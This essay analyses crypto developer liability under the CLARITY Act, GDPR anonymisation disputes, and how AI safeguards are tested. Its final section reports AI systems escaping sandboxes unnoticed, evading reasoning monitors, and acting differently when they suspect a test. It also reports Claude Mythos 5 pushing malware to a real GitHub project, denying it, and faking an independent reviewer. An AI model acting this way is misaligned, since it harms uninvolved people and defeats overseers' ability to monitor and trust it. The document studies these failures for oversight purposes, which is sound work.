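The bill later became part of the CLARITY Act, a much larger bill on crypto markets. The Senate Banking Committee's May 2026 text, the *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act*, added an exception for anyone who specifically intends to transfer money for someone else and knows that the money comes from crime or will support it. The exception preserves much of the law under which the jury convicted Storm, but prosecutors would have to prove intent as well as knowledge. The accompanying fact sheet, *The CLARITY Act Protects Software Developers While Promoting Responsible DeFi Innovation*, describes the protected group as developers "who do not control customer funds".

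For trading protocols, the CLARITY Act has a broader test, which decides whether securities and money-laundering rules can apply to the people in charge. A protocol would not count as decentralized if any one of the following were true:

- A person or coordinated group can control it or materially change how it works.
- It does not run solely on transparent rules already written in its code.
- A person or group under common control can use the protocol to restrict or block its users.

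The bill does not count a vote by token holders as control by a group unless the holders are under common control or have agreed to act together. It sets no percentage at which a large holder would count as in control, so the SEC would have to settle cases like the one with 6 million tokens. The bill treats the voters as separate people, whereas the derivatives regulator sued the token holders of the trading protocol Ooki DAO as a single association.

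The bill also lets a security council take temporary emergency measures against a cyberattack without making the protocol centralized, which addresses the objection that nobody can repair a protocol nobody controls. The council must follow limits published in advance, no single member may control it, and it may not use its powers for upgrades unrelated to the attack. This is better than relying on a developer's good faith, as the industry's August 2025 proposal did for young protocols, because outsiders can check the council's actions against the published limits.

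The test's third condition repeats the incentive problem from the Tornado Cash case. A developer who keeps the power to block criminals within the protocol would come under supervision, but could avoid it by not building in that power. The bill partly makes up for this by requiring the Treasury to issue guidance on the sanctions and anti-money-laundering duties of websites that send users' commands to a protocol, if Americans own or operate them. The guidance could include screening wallets with commercial tracing tools. It would apply to a website like Tornado Cash's even if no one controlled the contracts behind it.

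### The Senate vote and what followed

Police organisations had worried that the developer protections would help criminals. Paul Hastings' *Senate Releases Updated Clarity Act Text, SEC Commissioner Addresses Crypto Vaults* reports that the Fraternal Order of Police opposed the bill for this reason in April 2026 but supported it on 24 July. By then the Senate had published a combined text with a new section on law enforcement tools. In *Reacting to the Latest Senate Clarity Act Text* (2026), the DeFi Education Fund welcomed that text because it left the Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act unchanged.

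On 15 September 2026 the bill received 49 votes to 50, short of the 60 it needed to move forward. All the Democrats and four Republicans voted against it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). The vote was on whether to take up the bill, not on final passage, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Frames CLARITY Act Dispute Around Crypto Contract Terms* (2026). Senators were also divided over other parts of the bill, so the vote was not a verdict on the control tests.

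The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate revives it first. On 1 December, House Democrats Steven Horsford and Josh Gottheimer raised the possibility of a new version in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Horsford, Gottheimer Point to Possible New CLARITY Act Version in 2027* (2026). Until Congress acts, American developers have to rely on FinCEN's 2019 guidance, which the Treasury may withdraw, and they face a criminal statute that Judge Failla has read as not requiring control.

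## Checking a claim that data are no longer personal

The developers of Tornado Cash argued that nobody controlled their contracts, so there was nobody to regulate. Data companies similarly argue that once nobody can tie a record to a person, privacy law has nobody to protect. This is the strongest claim in privacy that a built-in safeguard can replace oversight, because European law accepts it. A company that truly anonymises its records may keep them forever, sell them and put them to new uses without asking anyone.

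Such complete relief makes sense because a company cannot show a patient her record, or delete it, if it cannot find out which record is hers. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025) that the law cannot impose duties that depend on knowing who someone is if the organisation has no means of finding out.

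Under the GDPR, whether data are personal depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person. The CJEU excludes a means if the risk of identification is insignificant in practice, either because a law prohibits identifying the person or because doing so would take disproportionate time, money and labour. A company therefore does not have to prove that identification is impossible in theory, but it has to consider what other people know as well as what its own files contain.

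### Why deleting names is not enough

Imagine a town of 50,000 people, half of them men and half women, whose birth dates are spread evenly over 70 years. A hospital there publishes its records without names but leaves in each patient's birth date and sex. Seventy years contain about 25,570 days, which gives about 51,140 combinations of date and sex. Each of a patient's 49,999 neighbours has a 1 in 51,140 chance of having the same combination as the patient. The chance that none of them does is

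(1 − 1/51,140)^49,999 ≈ 0.38

So about 38% of residents, or 19,000 people, have a combination that nobody else has. If the hospital also publishes which of ten equal districts each patient lives in, there are ten times as many possible combinations, and the proportion rises to about 91%.

| Details left in the record | Possible combinations | Average number of people in each | People who share theirs with nobody |
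|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date and sex | 51,140 | 1 | 38% |
| Birth date, sex and district | 511,400 | 0.1 | 91% |
| Birth year, sex and district | 1,400 | 36 | Almost none |

The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code were enough to single out 87% of Americans. In 2006, Philippe Golle recalculated the figure as 63%.

A unique record in a file doesn't identify the patient by itself. To name the patient, someone also needs a second source, such as an electoral register, that contains both the name and the same details. If the register is incomplete, the only match in it may be the wrong person. But the hospital doesn't control which other lists exist, and a neighbour or employer may already know the patient's birthday.

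The usual remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to make the details coarser. Publishing the birth year instead of the full date hides each resident among about 35 others. This stops working once a record contains something rare. If five people in the town have a certain disease, each has a more than 99% chance of being the only one of the five with their combination of birth year, sex and district. The date of every prescription and doctor's appointment also reduces the number of people a record could match, so long medical histories are particularly hard to anonymise.

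### What the CJEU decided in *EDPS v SRB*

The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After it stepped in at the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017, it had to decide whether the bank's former shareholders and creditors deserved compensation, and it invited their comments. Commenters first had to prove who they were. The SRB kept their identity documents apart from the comments and gave each comment a random 33-digit code. In June 2019 it sent 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had carried out a valuation for the case. Only the SRB could use the codes to link a comment to the person who wrote it.

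The SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. After five complaints, the EDPS found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform people of the possible recipients of their data. The SRB answered that Deloitte had received no personal data.

The EDPS argues that pseudonymised data stay personal for everyone as long as somebody holds the key. Nobody disputed that the SRB could identify the authors, and the EDPS (2025) told the judges that this should have been the starting point. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) supported the EDPS, warning that if data stopped being personal on reaching an outside company, a controller could remove them from the law's protection by sending them away, even where the company's work put people at significant risk. The SRB, supported by the European Commission, argued that the data had to be judged from the recipient's position, and Deloitte had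 never had access to the identities.

On 4 September 2025 the CJEU gave each side part of what it wanted. It rejected the EDPS's general rule and held that pseudonymised data can be anonymous for a recipient if the recipient can neither undo the protection nor work out the identities in another way, such as by comparing the data with other sources. The court did not decide whether Deloitte met these conditions.

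The court did not need to, because it also rejected the SRB's defence. The duty to name possible recipients arises when an organisation collects data, so that people can decide whether to hand over their data. The SRB knew who everyone was at that point. The court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), says that the right perspective depends on the circumstances of each case. The judges sent the SRB's one remaining argument back to the lower court.

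The judgment also limits what a recipient can do with data that are anonymous to it. If it passes them to someone who may be able to identify the people, the data count as personal both for that transfer and for what the new holder does with them, so a company in Deloitte's position could not simply publish the comments.

The EDPS at first reprimanded the SRB, but in its revised decision it took no corrective measures, in light of the safeguards the SRB had used to protect people.

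The British retailer DSG Retail tried to take the recipient's perspective much further. Hackers had collected details of more than 5.6 million payment cards from its tills, in most cases only the card number and expiry date. DSG argued that its legal duty to keep personal data secure did not cover this theft because the thieves could not identify the cardholders. One tribunal agreed, but the Court of Appeal rejected the argument in February 2026, as Stalla-Bourdillon (2026) explains in *Cracking the Anonymisation Test*. A company that can identify its customers must therefore protect their data even from thieves who cannot identify them.

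### IQVIA's health databases

IQVIA Opérations France sells studies of diseases and treatments based on two databases, one supplied by about 14,000 pharmacies and the other by several thousand doctors. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, had authorised both on certain conditions. After a television report led to complaints, the CNIL carried out inspections and found that IQVIA had broken those conditions. According to the CNIL's *Health data* (2026), IQVIA did not regularly analyse its connection logs for suspicious activity, and staff could open the doctors' database without multi-factor authentication. None of the four pharmacies the CNIL checked had told customers about the data transfer, and the pharmacy software sent customers' data even when they had refused. The CNIL fined the company €5 million on 26 May 2026.

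IQVIA argued in its defence that privacy law did not apply at all. It relied on the SRB judgment, and the comparison had some basis, since other firms replaced patients' identities with codes before the data reached IQVIA's servers.

The CNIL rejected the defence partly because of what was in the databases. Every patient had a unique identifier that made it possible to follow their care over time. The records gave the patient's year of birth, sex, doctor and prescriptions. Records from doctors could also include marital status, number of children, diagnoses, weight and sick leave. Stephenson Harwood's *Anonymisation through the eyes of the French Data Protection Authority* (2026) reports that the CNIL looked at whether someone could single out a person, link records about the same person, or infer new facts. Its example was a patient with a rare disease, whom anyone could identify within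 minutes from public social media posts.

IQVIA's role also counted against it. Deloitte had only received the SRB's comments, whereas IQVIA had chosen the firms that did the coding, hired them or set their specifications. The CNIL therefore treated all the processing, from the pharmacy to the database, as one operation under IQVIA's control.

The company also said that it had no intention of identifying anyone and that its contracts forbade doing so. The CNIL replied that what matters is the ability to identify people, and that a contract is not a legal prohibition. IQVIA's case was also weaker because it had never disputed that the data were personal before the SRB judgment, and because its notice for display in pharmacies describes the data as pseudonymised, while assuring customers that the data cannot be used to identify them.

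Stephenson Harwood, a law firm that advises companies on such questions, criticises the CNIL for not assessing how likely anyone was to use the means of identification it had found. The criticism is partly fair, because the legal test is about means "reasonably likely" to be used. The British regulator gives this likelihood more weight, and asks what a motivated intruder could achieve. The CNIL also held that if one patient can be identified, the whole database is personal, and few detailed medical databases would count as anonymous under that rule. That rule is easier to defend if the company cannot tell in advance which patients are identifiable, because it then cannot pick out the records that are safe to exempt.

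An earlier French case relied on a more direct test of the data. In February 2026 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, upheld the CNIL's findings against companies in the Cegedim group. One database held 13.4 million consultations under 4 million patient codes, and the other held about 78 million customer identifiers from 8,500 pharmacies. Stalla-Bourdillon reports that the CNIL needed little more than an ordinary spreadsheet and the companies' own lists of codes to reconstruct individual patients' care. The court considered it irrelevant that nobody had identified a patient by name.

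### World's iris codes

World, formerly Worldcoin, offers people a digital identity to prove that they are human and have registered only once. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises and converts the images into an iris code, a string of 0s and 1s. The system compares the new code with every registered code by counting the positions where they differ. If the new code differs from a registered one in only a few positions, the system treats the person as already registered and rejects them. New users receive some of the project's cryptocurrency, so people have a reason to try to register twice.

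Until May 2024, the Worldcoin Foundation stored the codes as plain text. It then adopted secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate a result together without any of them seeing all the data. The foundation split each stored code into two shares and gave one to each of two companies. Either share alone looks like random numbers.

A simplified example shows how the companies can compare codes without putting them back together. Suppose the stored code is 1, 0, 1, 1. The first company holds 7, 4, 9, 2 and the second holds 4, 6, 2, 9. The last digits of the sums are 1, 0, 1, 1, but neither company could tell that from its own numbers. A new visitor's code is 1, 0, 0, 1. Each company adds its numbers where the visitor's code has a 0 and subtracts them where it has a 1:

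- First company: −7 + 4 + 9 − 2 = 4
- Second company: −4 + 6 + 2 − 9 = −5

Adding these results to the number of 1s in the visitor's code gives 4 − 5 + 2 = 1. The two codes differ in one place, so the visitor is probably the same person.

World argued that not even the original codes were personal data. It said that it had not linked them to names, that nobody could rebuild an iris from a code, and that outsiders had neither the Orb nor its private algorithm. Once the codes were split into shares, it said, even the foundation could no longer reassemble them, and its contracts with the two companies included a penalty for merging the shares.

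The Bavarian data protection authority, BayLDA, was responsible because the foundation's European subsidiary is in Bavaria. It rejected all of this in an order it announced in *Erste Ergebnisse der Worldcoin-Untersuchung* (2024). The main reason, given in BayLDA (2025), is that the system exists to tell one person from everyone else. Splitting the codes changed the number of calculations, but World could still recognise a returning visitor by their iris and refuse to register them. In the example above, too, the visitor is caught even though nobody reassembles the stored code.

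BayLDA also doubted that the separation was real. Both companies worked for the foundation and had to follow its instructions, and one was its wholly owned subsidiary. The foundation could change those instructions or waive the penalty. Both companies kept their shares of the data with the same cloud provider, Amazon, and a hacker or a government agency might also obtain both shares. In BayLDA's view, the split was at most pseudonymisation.

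Some of BayLDA's reasoning is less well supported. It said that the foundation could produce matching codes from good photographs on social media. World replied that such pictures lack the resolution and infrared light that the Orb needs, and BayLDA did not report testing this. BayLDA also had not yet examined the new system in technical detail, and relied on World's slides and contracts. But an examination probably would not answer the main objection, because a perfectly built system would recognise people even more reliably.

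The order requires the foundation to delete codes and shares it had collected through its European business, to obtain explicit consent for storing new ones, and to let users have theirs erased. World had resisted erasure because someone banned from a website could have their code deleted, register again and return. This is a real drawback of the order, but it bears on how privacy law should apply, not whether it should.

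The new design may still help World on security. BayLDA's reprimand for plain-text storage covers only the period up to 14 May 2024, and BayLDA left open whether the split codes are secure enough. It also said it might view the shares differently if a truly independent third party held some of them on its own authority. World appealed and, according to Euronews (2024), asked for a ruling on whether its technology meets the EU's definition of anonymisation. Most of the deadlines in the order start only when the decision becomes final, so the appeal postpones them.

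### Whether an AI model can be anonymous

AI developers can similarly argue that personal data are only in the training set, because a language model consists of numerical weights rather than a list of records. Hamburg's data protection authority took this view of large language models in a discussion paper in July 2024. However, researchers have got models to reproduce names, addresses and other text from their training data.

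The EDPB addressed this question in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. Under the opinion, a model can be anonymous, but only if two risks are insignificant: that someone extracts personal data about people in the training set from the model itself, and that a user obtains such data through queries, deliberately or by accident. A model designed to provide information about those people cannot be anonymous.

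The developer has to document its case. Regulators can ask how it selected and cleaned the training data, which techniques it used to limit memorisation, and how the model withstood known attacks. In one such attack, membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's data were in the training set. How the model is released also matters, since far more people can attack a model that anyone can download than one a company uses internally.

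Failed attacks are limited evidence that data are no longer personal. If testers send 1,000 random queries and extract nothing, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of similar queries would succeed. But a popular model may receive millions of queries a day, and attackers do not choose theirs at random. The EDPB set no figure for "insignificant", so developers and regulators still have to argue each case.

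A developer has much to gain from showing that its model is anonymous. If it trains a model unlawfully on personal data but the finished model is truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to the model's later operation. Regulators can still penalise the unlawful training, and the GDPR still covers any personal data that users type in.

### Relief for encryption and de-identified health records

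Encryption can qualify a company for a smaller exemption that is easier to check. Under Article 34 of the GDPR, a company that encrypted the stolen files may not have to tell people about a breach that puts them at high risk. A regulator can verify whether the files were encrypted, how strong the method was, and whether the thief also got the key. The company must still report the breach to the regulator, normally within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The regulator can still order the company to tell the people affected.

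The protection may not last, because a thief can keep the encrypted files until the key leaks or someone finds a flaw in the method. Encryption also doesn't help if an intruder logs in with an employee's password and sees what the employee would see, or if the company loses its only copy of a patient's records. But the relief is proportionate to the safeguard, because it lifts one duty in the situation where encryption helps most.

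Under the privacy rule of the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), hospitals and insurers can use or sell health records freely once they have de-identified them by one of two methods. The "safe harbor" method requires them to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers and all dates more exact than a year. They may keep the first three digits of a postcode only if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover. They must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone. Under the other method, a qualified expert determines that the risk of identification is very small and documents the analysis.

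The list works well for the risk it was designed to address. In the imaginary town, it would leave only birth year and sex, so each resident would share a combination with about 356 others. In *Harder Than You Think*, Kwok and Lafky (2011) tested the method on about 15,000 real records and correctly identified two patients.

However, HIPAA's list of identifiers to remove does not include diagnoses or prescriptions. IQVIA's databases contained the year of birth rather than the full date, but the CNIL still found that patients could be identified from the other data. A fixed list is easy to follow and inspect, but it cannot account for new sources of data such as social media. An expert can, although the rule does not require the expert to be independent of the company that wants to sell the data. HIPAA also does not stop a buyer outside the health system from trying to identify patients.

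### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission had supported the SRB in court. In November 2025 it proposed writing its reading of the judgment into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. Under the proposed definition, information would not be personal for an organisation that could not itself identify the person, even if a later recipient could. The proposal would also let the Commission set criteria for when pseudonymised data stop being personal.

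Supporters can fairly say that the proposal would give researchers and small companies more certainty, and that the CJEU had already accepted that data can be personal for one holder and not for another. But the proposal would weaken the part of that judgment that protects people when data move on to someone who can identify them. The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change in a joint opinion. They also objected to the Commission's new power because it could in effect let the Commission decide how far privacy law reaches, which they said was a job for independent regulators supervised by the courts.

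About a month before the proposal, the Commission itself had agreed to a stricter approach in draft guidelines published with the EDPB. The guidelines cover the search data that the largest search engines must share with competitors in anonymised form. As Stalla-Bourdillon explains it, the draft requires technical changes to the data, and contracts, access limits and monitoring can reduce the remaining risk but cannot replace those changes. Stalla-Bourdillon doubts that removing names and blurring a few details would be enough for search queries, because people can type anything about themselves into them.

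The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, rejected the new definition in a text dated 20 February 2026. The definition cannot become law unless both the Council and the European Parliament agree to it. In July, the EDPB was still interpreting the existing definition in its draft guidelines on anonymisation.

The Commission's wording would probably not have helped IQVIA or World, because the CNIL found that patients could be identified by reasonable means and BayLDA found that the foundation could recognise its own users. The change would matter most to companies that buy coded data, which would no longer have to consider what their own customers could do with the data.

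## Testing whether AI safeguards work

An AI model that reveals someone's address can breach privacy law. Developers of the most capable models also have to prevent more serious harms, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon or attacking computers that its user never asked it to touch. No single safeguard reliably prevents these harms, so companies combine several. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls this defence in depth.

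### The layers of protection

Some of these safeguards apply to AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment.

| Layer | How it works | Harm it mainly addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | People rate the model's answers, and further training favors the kind they prefer | Dangerous requests, and harmful actions by an agent | Raters make mistakes, and determined users still get round refusals |
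| Filters | Separate programs block dangerous requests and answers | Dangerous requests that the model itself would answer | Filters miss some dangerous requests and block some harmless ones |
| Monitoring of use | Software and staff look for suspicious behavior by users and agents | Misuse spread over many requests, and agents that exceed their instructions | Each step may look harmless |
| Limits on access | The company vets customers, or confines an agent to a closed environment called a sandbox | Misuse by strangers, and damage by agents | A confined agent can do less useful work |
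| Protection of the weights | The company restricts who can copy the model's files | Theft of the model | A thief can run the model without the company's other controls |

Different customers may get different layers of safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards for biology and cybersecurity (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offered the earlier Mythos 5 only to invited organisations for defensive security work, without the filters built into Fable 5. For those customers, restricting access has to prevent much of the misuse that the filters would otherwise block. A regulator therefore needs test results for the combination of safeguards and access limits that applies to each group of customers.

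### Models that anyone can download

Filters, monitoring and limits on access normally run on the developer's own computers. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model elsewhere without these safeguards. The model's trained refusals come with the download, but the new owner can change them through further training. The developer cannot recall the copies or repair them if someone later finds a flaw.

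In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of governing AI models in use. Fifteen rely on technology that large commercial providers already run, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that operates the model itself. Further training removes the safeguards inside a model, though controls on a hosting company's platform can survive it.

Developers of downloadable models can leave dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues consider this promising, because a model that never learned much about a subject can provide little information about it. Filtering works better for a broad field of knowledge than for a narrow behavior, and sorting such large datasets is expensive and error-prone. The developer of a downloadable model should therefore get credit only for protection that remains after skilled testers have tried to retrain the model.

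### What a safeguard test measures

Testers usually act as attackers and record how often they succeed or how long it takes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, looks for universal jailbreaks, which are general ways of getting round a model's safety rules. According to the British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), the time AISI's experts needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, an increase of about 40 times.

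This is real progress, and it probably deters people with little skill or patience. But the institute found a way round every system it tested. The hours also don't measure the share of harm the safeguards stop, which a regulator needs to know to compare the remaining harm with the cost of oversight. That share depends on who attacks the model and whether they can reuse a method someone else found. Bengio and colleagues similarly report that attacks now succeed less often, but still fairly often.

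A filter's test results need to include its false alarms. Suppose a company receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the others would stop 95 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one in 100 blocked requests would be dangerous. A stricter filter could catch more dangerous requests, but it would also block more biologists and security researchers with good reasons for asking.

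Testers also learn more if they can switch the layers off one at a time. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio did this for OpenAI before the November 2026 release of GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how testers asked several versions of the model for help evading biosecurity screening. The model refused every time with all the production safeguards on, but an early version rarely refused with the filters off, unlike its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every request even without the filters.

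The filters had hidden a weakness in the model's training, so a test of the finished product alone would have missed it. Until OpenAI fixed it, anyone who got past the filters would have met little further resistance on this task. The episode illustrates the value of both layered protection and outside testing. The fix would be more convincing if the new version also refused kinds of dangerous requests other than those OpenAI had just learned about from SecureBio.

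### Whether monitors can still catch an agent

Monitoring matters most when an agent works for hours without a person watching. Developers often use a second AI model to monitor the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which the agent works through a problem. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell from such evidence what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

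Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) summarised the main results in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. A model's written reasoning reveals less when the model can do more of the work without writing it down.

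The institute also told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in only about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

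The 45% measures how well the monitor does once refusals have failed, and the 16% measures refusals and the monitor together. A developer could fairly quote the 16% for a model that behaves as this one did, but a regulator who worries that someone will remove the refusals should use the 45%. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct requires long reasoning or is hard to hide, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

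### Claude Mythos 5 and the real software project

In July 2026 the institute was running capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute found 19 forbidden actions on the real internet in 122 runs of seven models. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

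In the worst case, Mythos 5 first tried the permitted methods and failed. It then submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An outside programmer warned that the code was malware. The model denied this and used a second fake account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong, according to the institute's timeline as described by Willison (2026). The project's maintainer never accepted the code, and the institute found no real-world harm.

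The institute had given the models internet access and switched off their cyber filters to measure their full abilities. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the conditions and reports forbidden actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had already attributed this and other incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the company's models: a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it carry on.

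The institute investigated the second fault by replaying the incident in a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). The researchers stopped the replay just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, added evidence to the model's notes that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let it continue. It kept attacking in every sample, even after 16 such additions. When they asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. When the notes also included an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

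The incident is strong evidence that training alone did not restrain Mythos 5 during long cybersecurity tasks. It also shows why a model's answers to moral questions are poor evidence of how it will act. It cannot show whether the missing filters would have stopped the attack, or how often the model would do something similar in ordinary use. According to iTnews, the institute believes the test conditions did not reflect commercial use. They were closer to the conditions for invited Mythos 5 customers, who also work without Fable's filters, than to those for the public.

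The same fault can defeat two safeguards at once. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed a similar incident at the company, because the model's faulty reasoning would have made its actions look justified. Outside testing also carries risks, since in this case a government body exposed strangers to an attack. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests, and is adding real-time monitoring.

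### When two tests disagree

Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether other models would do the same by running eight models through 100 simulated scenarios with the cyber filters off. Each scenario gave the model a cybersecurity task and an opportunity to attack someone unconnected with the task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none.

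OpenAI designed its own test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the result as evidence that Astra is the company's best-behaved model. The institute's test ranked the same two OpenAI models in the opposite order.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
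| UK AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | 7% | 32% |

The tests used different tasks, so both results can be correct. Astra also wrote in 89% of the institute's runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it believed nobody would suffer. The attacks were still outside its instructions. Because results can differ between tasks, a regulator has to choose the test in advance.

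### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. It can make a test misleading because the model may behave better than it would in use. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish this from simulation awareness, in which a model suspects that its surroundings are fake. Simulation awareness can make a model behave worse than it would in use, as may have happened with Astra.

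Evaluation awareness could make a model look much safer in tests than it is in ordinary use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of runs when it suspects a test and in 20% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, testers will see misbehavior in 0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 20%, or about 2.7% of runs. If it suspects a test only 10% of the time in ordinary use, it will misbehave in about 18% of those runs, nearly seven times as often.

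The 96% in the calculation comes from one pre-release test, in which the UK institute found that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in that share of runs. The result appeared alongside UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The other percentages are invented because nobody has published them for this model. A model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily act differently.

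Anthropic staff examined models' internal activity during an automated audit, and a second AI model judged whether awareness of the test had shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it had in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts and 36% of Opus 5.5's. The criticism in the title is justified, because Anthropic gave little indication of whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. Readers therefore cannot correct the other results for this effect.

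OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) found that the company's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. According to passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These changes weaken both testing before release and monitoring afterwards.

Researchers can measure how test awareness affects a model's behavior by changing what the model believes about its situation. In a 2025 experiment on OpenAI models, summarized in *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights September 25*, removing signs of test awareness from the model's reasoning raised covert rule-breaking from 13.2% to 24.2%. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did the reverse, using a task that tempts models to cheat. Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in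 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. Adding the same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The author did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but a regulator could ask developers for the same comparison on a larger scale.

Evaluation awareness also makes real improvement hard to prove. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. But Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that its conduct might be being tested, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over into use. A developer could strengthen its case with records from real use, where a model has less reason to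 suspect a test.

### Mathematical proof of safety

Some researchers want to replace tests of AI safeguards with mathematical proof. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that powerful AI should run only if it comes with a proof that it meets stated safety requirements. Finding a proof may take a very capable AI, but a short, simple program can check it, so people would not have to trust the AI that wrote the proof or the company that owns it. If this worked for every important harm, it would be a very strong argument for lighter oversight.

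*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, sets out the parts a guaranteed safe AI system would need. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. If the world model is correct, a verifier can then prove that the AI meets the specification, or put an upper limit on the probability that it fails to.

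A proof that a safeguard meets its specification can leave out sensor failure, as the Boeing 737 MAX shows. A proof that MCAS always pushed the nose down when its sensor reported too steep an angle would have held during both crashes, when the readings were false. A specification about the aircraft's true angle would have been better, but proving that MCAS met it would have required a world model in which sensors can fail.

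An error in the world model can easily outweigh the precision of the proof. Suppose a proof limits the chance of disaster to one in a million if the world model is right, and the chance that the model omits something important is one in 1,000. The overall chance of disaster could then be as high as

1/1,000 + 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1/1,000

A proof 100 times stronger would barely change the total. A substantial change would require better evidence about the world model, which has to come from observation and testing.

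General-purpose AI makes both parts harder. Nobody has written a mathematical definition of "do not help anyone make a weapon" that covers every conversation, or built a world model that predicts what people will do with an answer. Bengio and colleagues note that existing verification methods depend on assumptions and rarely perform competitively in practice.

Proofs have become much easier to obtain. In November 2026, for example, Mowshowitz noted that Claude had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Such methods suit ordinary software better than a whole AI model, because the software's job is easier to define. A developer could prove, for instance, that a sandbox never connects an agent to an address outside an approved list. In such a sandbox, with GitHub left off the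 list, Mythos 5 could not have reached GitHub, however it reasoned.

Someone still has to decide what belongs on the list, because the program that checks a proof will accept a list with or without GitHub. An outside reviewer would also have to confirm that the company is running the software it proved, and that the hardware and other programs don't provide a way around it. If the reviewer confirms this, the proof could justify exempting the company from repeated tests of the sandbox's connection rules, but not from tests of the model. Proofs that take little work to write would also let a regulator require a new one with every update, which would be impractical if each took specialists months.

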